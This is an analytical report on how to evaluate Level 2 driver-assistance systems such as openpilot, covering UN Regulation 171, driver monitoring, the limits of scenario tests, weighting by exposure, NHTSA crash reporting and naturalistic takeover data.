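UN Regulation 171, the approval rule for Level 2 cars, has been in force since September 2024. A car must meet its requirements both for how it drives and for how it monitors the driver. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists 61 countries and other parties that apply the regulation (*UN R171*, 2025).

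Governments adopted the latest revision, the 02 series, in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). It strengthens driver monitoring but also allows more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres that the system starts itself. Norway's representative warned that this could bring such systems too close to automated driving (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, 2026). Further supplements went forward for a vote in November 2026.

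China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before extending them. The chair of the drafting group replied that each revision adds new uses and is not meant to fix safety problems, which does not answer the question. The chair of the parent committee said the committee would welcome safety data from all delegations.

In January 2026, China's representative said that the country was developing a national standard corresponding to the UN rule. In May, a Chinese expert objected that the UN's proposed category of "highway-like" roads does not fit China's road classes. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) defines highway-like roads as having at least two lanes, a limit of at least 80 km/h, a physical barrier between directions, and no at-grade junctions or crossings. A tester who wants results to count under both the UN and Chinese rules should therefore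 describe the simulated road by these features instead of calling it a motorway.

### openpilot's driver monitoring

comma.ai's device watches the driver with its own camera and sounds an alert when it detects distraction. In version 0.11.1 the company introduced a model that is better at detecting phones. It trained this model on images that a large vision-language model had labelled by answering whether the driver was using a phone, and checked the labelling on 1,000 images that people had labelled by hand. A further 80 images showed phones mounted on the dashboard but not in use. The labelling model avoided false alarms on all 80 only at a setting that caught about half of the real phone use.

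comma.ai also compared phone use on 71 devices over 60 days before the change and 20 days after it. Phone use fell significantly while openpilot was driving, and slightly while it was off. The company takes this as a sign that drivers changed their habits. There was no comparison group, though, and these devices ran development builds, whose users may differ from ordinary owners.

Less phone use is a benefit, since a driver looking at a screen can't see a stopped car. But comma.ai has not published how quickly drivers brake when openpilot fails to. The Autopilot drivers on the German track would have passed a check of only their hands and eyes, yet half of them came within a second of the dummy.

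## What scenario tests cannot show about safety on the road

A scenario test measures how a system handles the situations the testers chose. Inferring a crash rate from the results requires assuming that these situations represent all others and that the car would behave the same way outside the test, and neither assumption is reliable for openpilot.

### Untested situations

Drivers can use openpilot on any road and set it to speeds of up to 90 mph, according to 快科技's *999美元自己装一套智驾出事了！Openpilot涉5起事故致3死 NHTSA立案调查* (2026). At openpilot's braking limit of 3.5 m/s², a car needs 231 m to stop from 90 mph. Beck and colleagues ran their stopping tests at 30 mph, from which a car can stop in 26 m. A clean stop at 30 mph does not show that the network can detect a stationary car nine times as far away.

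Coverage figures can hide gaps in testing. Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, divided five parameters of pedestrian and cyclist scenarios into 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 values. They ran just over 1,000 scenarios and reported 100% coverage because every value of every parameter had appeared at least once. Nine well-chosen runs would also reach 100% by that measure. The five parameters have 15,120 combinations, so 1,000 runs cover at most about 7% of them. They also reported covering 87% of the combinations they classed as critical. That figure is more useful, but it depends on knowing in advance which combinations are critical.

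Which of two systems looks safer can depend on the starting states tested. Weng and colleagues compared an ACC that had emergency braking with a simulated driver that braked at no more than 3 m/s². The ACC was safe from more starting states at short gaps, but the simulated driver was safe from more at long gaps, because the ACC accelerated hard towards its set speed whenever the road ahead looked open.

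### How often each situation occurs

Most test reports give every scenario the same weight, but roads don't. Here is an invented example with two systems, A and B, and no driver to intervene:

| Scenario | Accident rate, A | Accident rate, B | Occurrences in 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower lead vehicle | 0% | 0% | 500 |
| Cut-in | 1% | 5% | 100 |
| Sudden stop | 50% | 20% | 1 |
| **Plain average** | **17%** | **8%** | |
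| **Accidents in 1,000 miles** | **1.5** | **5.2** | |

B's accident rate is half of A's on the plain average, but B would crash more than three times as often on the road. A hundred cut-ins in 1,000 miles is not an extreme assumption, because AAA's drivers in Los Angeles traffic met a cut-in that the system handled badly every 8.6 miles. B would be safer than A only if drivers met more than one sudden stop for every 7.5 cut-ins.

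Weighting crashes by severity can reverse the order again. B is ahead if a crash after a sudden stop counts more than about 13 times as much as a crash after a cut-in. Combining scenarios into one score therefore requires assumptions about how common and how serious each one is, even if the score is a simple average.

Weighting also makes small samples a bigger problem, because common scenarios have the most influence on the total. A system with a 5% accident rate in cut-ins has a 36% chance of completing 20 of them without an accident, so a tester could easily record a rate of 0% for B.

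Li and colleagues tested the same four autopilots on the CARLA Leaderboard and on their own avoidable but critical cases, and found significant discrepancies between the two evaluations. Such discrepancies are to be expected, and neither evaluation can replace the other, because a benchmark that mixes ordinary and dangerous driving is meant to estimate overall risk, while critical cases are meant to expose failures that a better system would have avoided.

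### Tests that leave out what the car reacts to

*Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, by Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues, describes Waymo's attempt to run existing driver-assistance tests on one of its driverless (Level 4) cars. The team chose some of the hardest available scenarios from Euro NCAP and NHTSA, but many of them never became dangerous. In the cut-out test, the car's sensors detected the stationary vehicle over the roof of the lead vehicle and the car slowed down early, so the team had to use a taller lead vehicle.

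The protocols specify the surface, the lane markings and the objects near the path, but not the parked vehicles or the junction further along the track that made the Waymo car slow down. The team deleted the junction and its stop sign from the car's map and covered the signs on the track. Without these changes, a laboratory would have tested a different scenario from the one in the protocol.

The engineers also made some tests harder, for example by reducing the gap in NHTSA's cut-in from 7.5 m to 6 m and then to 3 m. The car avoided contact in every run, with and without changes, but the paper still calls such tests "far from sufficient" for a Level 4 system. Waymo has an interest in that conclusion, because it recommends its own programme of thousands of scenario variations instead, which outsiders can't easily run. Even so, the practical problems the paper describes are specific enough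 to be convincing.

In Experimental mode openpilot chooses its own speed, so a bend or a traffic light at the edge of a test track could slow it down before the scenario begins. Harder settings are less useful for testing openpilot. In the 25 mph cut-in with 0.5 g braking, the car under test must brake at 3.3 m/s² if the gap is 6 m and at 4.0 m/s² if it is 3 m. The 3 m version was still easy for Waymo's car, but with openpilot it would only confirm the system's braking limit.

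Test equipment also limits what these tests can show. The robotic platform that carried the target vehicle could not repeatedly brake harder than 0.5 g without damaging its wheels. The team estimated that none of the car-to-car scenarios had a high probability of causing severe injuries, even in the worst case. Track tests of this kind are therefore least informative about fatal high-speed crashes.

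### From the simulator to the road

In tests by Beck and colleagues, the software-only runs made stopping look safer than it was with the real RAV4 on rollers. In car following, the simulated car did worse than the real one because it steered more aggressively and strayed further from the lane centre. The errors went in opposite directions, so a tester can't correct a simulator with one safety factor.

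Some results did transfer from replays to the real car. The network's distance errors in replays of a recorded path had a correlation of −0.90 with the real car's minimum time to collision (TTC) in the same weather. This is good evidence that replays can rank weather conditions by danger, although the correlation is based on nine averages.

The real car on the rollers still received CARLA's images, so the comparison covers brakes and steering but not cameras. Oddly, openpilot stopped most safely in sun glare, which may be due to the network or to how CARLA draws the sun. To find out, someone would have to repeat the stopping test on a track at sunset.

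Rain in these tests changed only the camera image, not the car's grip. That may not matter much for openpilot's own braking, because 3.5 m/s² needs a friction coefficient of only 0.36. The factory AEB and an alert driver can brake harder, so they depend more on grip. If friction falls from 0.9 to 0.45, an AEB that could brake at 8 m/s² can manage only 4.4 m/s², and its stopping distance from 50 mph grows from 31 to 57 m, while openpilot's stays at 71 m. Tests with dry-road grip therefore overstate how much the AEB or an alert driver could help in the wet.

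Cars also brake differently, and a simulation models the brakes of only one car. A Volkswagen ID.4 took 0.6 to 1.1 seconds to reach a gentle braking target, but that result applies only to that car, and openpilot supports more than 325 models.

### Tuning to known tests

A manufacturer that knows the exact speeds and gaps of a test can make its system perform well under those conditions and few others. AAA's latest tests are consistent with this. Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026) reports that four 2026 model-year cars all avoided a collision in the standardised left-turn tests, but three crashed when another vehicle turned into their path instead.

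A system that passes a published test but fails in a second situation may not have been tuned to the test. The second situation may be harder, or outside what the makers designed the system to do. A better check is to change a published test slightly without making it harder. If a car avoids a stationary target at 60, 70 and 80 km/h but hits it at 65, or passes with one model of target car and fails with another of the same size, difficulty can't be the explanation. With enough repeats to rule out chance, that pattern would be strong evidence of tuning.

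Schnelle and colleagues point out that when a system uses maps, whoever draws the map of the test track can also influence the result by making the test easier, even by accident.

openpilot's code is public, so anyone can check whether its planner treats a known test case specially. The neural network can't be read in that way. comma.ai's own planner tests have fixed published values, and developers change the code until it passes them, which is normal engineering. An outside tester should pick different values for exactly that reason, and should keep some of them unpublished for use on the next release.

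### Crash reports and the missing mileage

The main US source of crash data on Level 2 systems is NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. It requires named manufacturers to report a crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it and somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian was hit. Until an amendment took effect on 16 June 2025, manufacturers also had to report a Level 2 crash if a vehicle had to be towed away, according to NHTSA. In May 2026, NHTSA asked for approval to keep collecting the reports for another three years.

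Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026) counts 207 Tesla crashes in May 2026 and 3,763 since records began, about 85% of all reports for Level 2 systems. (FSD is Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable Level 2 system.) Tesla's total for January to June rose from 476 in 2025 to 826 in 2026. The narrower reporting rules should have lowered the 2026 figure, but more cars and more miles could explain the rise.

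Nobody can turn these counts into rates, because NHTSA does not require manufacturers to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. The counts also depend on how many of its crashes a company learns about. If two carmakers each had 100 reportable crashes, one that receives data from its cars automatically might learn of 95, while one that relies on customers to call might learn of 20. The first would then appear almost five times as dangerous. NHTSA warns that the data should not be taken as statistically representative.

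The reports also often lack detail. Tesla redacts the description in 99.9% of its reports, along with the software version, so outsiders can't separate Autopilot crashes from FSD crashes. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, had the same problem when they reported on new filings in November.

openpilot shows how much depends on mileage. Suppose its 30,000 US users each drive 5,000 miles a year with it engaged, and that both fatal crashes in NHTSA's investigation happened within one year. That would be 1.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. If the users drive only 1,000 miles each, it would be 6.7. Even if the mileage were known exactly, two crashes are so few that the 95% range around 1.3 would run from 0.2 to 4.8.

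Good mileage data allow much firmer conclusions. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used mileage figures for Waymo's driverless cars and found that their rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. They had to read each crash description to decide whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and only 22% of the reports met or might have met that standard. They call this method unsustainable as the number of incidents grows, and it would be impossible with Tesla's redacted reports.

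Companies can publish their own crash rates, but they choose the definitions. Senator Markey's office (2026) objects that Tesla compared airbag crashes in its own cars with the broader category of tow-away crashes in federal data, and compared its fairly new cars with the whole US fleet. Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on at impact or within the five seconds before it. If a driver saw a stopped lorry, took over from FSD and hit the lorry seven seconds later, the crash would count under NHTSA's 30-second rule, but Tesla would not count it against FSD.

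### Investigations

NHTSA's investigation of openpilot covers three generations of comma.ai's device and, as 汽车商业评论 reports, merging vehicles as well as stationary or slow ones. Unlike a simulation, the investigation can establish that a type of failure happens on real roads, with real cameras and drivers, but it can't show how often, because nobody reports the stopped cars that openpilot handled properly.

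Some of the cars in the five crashes may also have been running forks, modified versions of openpilot that 快科技 reports bypass some of the official safety limits. Until NHTSA publishes the software version and logs for each crash, testers can use the investigation to choose which scenario to run, but not to predict the result.

### Takeovers recorded with openpilot devices

Crashes are rare, but drivers often take over from these systems. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, recorded on openpilot-based devices. Each clip contains video and vehicle data from ten seconds before the assistance switched off to ten seconds after. In about two-thirds of the clips, the factory system was driving and the device only recorded, so most of the data describe Level 2 driving in general.

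The researchers picked out 749 safety-critical cases and labelled the traffic situation in each. Labels can overlap.

| Situation | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closing rapidly on a vehicle in the lane | 323 | 43% |
| of which the recorded lead vehicle did not match the video | 97 | 13% |
| Sudden cut-in | 82 | 11% |

Judging by this table, slower, stopped and braking lead vehicles deserve the space they get in test plans. In 97 cases, the logged data omitted the vehicle ahead, showed it late or contradicted the video. A planner-only test would not reproduce these cases because it supplies the lead vehicle's exact position.

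In the rapid-closing cases, drivers' hardest braking in the three seconds after takeover had a median of 3.3 m/s², just inside openpilot's limit, and exceeded 5 m/s² in 17% of cases. In about half of these cases, then, drivers braked no harder than openpilot is allowed to. Earlier braking by the system might have been enough, although the later a driver takes over, the harder they have to brake.

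The danger often continued after the driver took over. In 78.5% of 2,031 cases where the car was still closing on the lead vehicle when the assistance switched off, the minimum time to collision was lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. Roughly a quarter of these conflicts were still unresolved after five seconds, which is a good reason to use a longer window for counting crashes. Tests should also keep recording after the driver takes over.

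Wang and Zhou also fitted a formula to how drivers braked after taking over:

braking = 3.21 × *v*^0.74 × *c* / *d*^1.22,

where *v* is the car's speed, *c* the closing speed and *d* the gap, in metres and seconds. A tester can use it as a human reference. In scenario S1, with the ego vehicle at 50 mph and 60 m behind a lead vehicle at 30 mph, it gives 1.9 m/s², nearly three times the braking required to avoid a collision. At 47 m, around where openpilot 0.9.7 seems to have started braking hard, it gives about 2.6 m/s², which is also what openpilot averaged. By this measure openpilot braked about as hard as a person would at that gap, but a person would have started sooner. The formula describes drivers who had just decided to intervene, so it probably brakes harder than people do in relaxed driving.

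The dataset can't be used to calculate a failure rate for openpilot because it consists of takeovers. Volunteers recorded much of it, and people who fit such a device to their car may supervise it differently from other drivers. The clips leave out approaches in which the assistance stayed on, but the full drives include them, and the researchers compared them with the takeovers.

### What scenario tests do better than road data

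Road data come too late to be used in deciding whether a new version is fit for release. To show with 95% confidence that a system has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company would need about 300 million miles without one. If openpilot drives 150 million miles a year, which is a guess, that would take two years, and comma.ai went from version 0.11.0 to 0.11.2 in seven months. Scenario tests take only hours, and the searches by Weng and colleagues needed fewer than 2,000 runs per system, or under 17 hours of driving.

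Exposure also matters less when a tester compares two versions of the same software. If the new version does at least as well as the old one in every scenario, it scores at least as well overall under any weighting. In the example above, A and B each did better in one scenario, so the result depended on the weights. Developers changing one part of the planner can often avoid such mixed results, and a scenario that gets worse shows them where to look. The comparison still covers only the scenarios in the set, and it needs enough runs to separate a real change from chance.

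Scenario tests can also expose a weakness before it hurts people. In 2022, Weng and colleagues reported that openpilot crashed into stationary vehicles in CARLA. Four years later, NHTSA opened an investigation into crashes of the same type. The simulated runs did not predict these crashes in detail, but they were a clear reason to run more realistic tests with stationary vehicles, which anyone with a desktop computer could have done.

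### Combining the two

Beale and colleagues used crash databases and recordings of ordinary driving to choose their track scenarios, then varied the conditions to reflect how real crashes differ. This improves the choice of scenarios, but does not give a crash rate for driving on the road.

Estimating an accident rate from scenario tests requires weighting the results by how often each scenario occurs on the road. A tester can run dangerous cases far more often than they occur and then give each one less weight, a method called importance sampling. Suppose close cut-ins make up 1% of all cut-ins on the road. The tester runs 100 close ones and 100 ordinary ones, and the system crashes in 20 of the close ones and none of the others. The estimated accident rate over all cut-ins is 1% × 20% + 99% × 0% = 0.2%.

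The second term, the accident rate in ordinary cut-ins, is the uncertain one. A hundred ordinary runs without an accident still allow a rate of up to 3%, so the true total could be fifteen times the estimate. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 ordinary runs without an accident. A planner-only test can do this in minutes, but a camera-based simulation at 100 seconds per run would take about 83 hours. Weng and colleagues note that earlier studies of this kind needed hundreds of millions of simulated runs to estimate the risk in car following. Their method avoids this by mapping the safe starting states instead of estimating a rate. A tester could then check how often recorded drives leave the safe region, which would account for exposure without simulating all of it.

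The weights have to come from data on real driving. The senators' letter asks NHTSA to collect miles travelled, numbers of vehicles, road type and operating conditions, as well as incidents that did not end in a crash, such as sudden unplanned stops. For openpilot, comma.ai may already be able to supply much of this. It compared phone use on 71 devices before and after a software change, so it can evidently measure how people use openpilot from one version to the next. If it published engaged miles by version, speed and road type, and the number of hard-braking takeovers, outsiders could weight their scenario results and check whether a release that did better in simulation also needed fewer such takeovers on the road.
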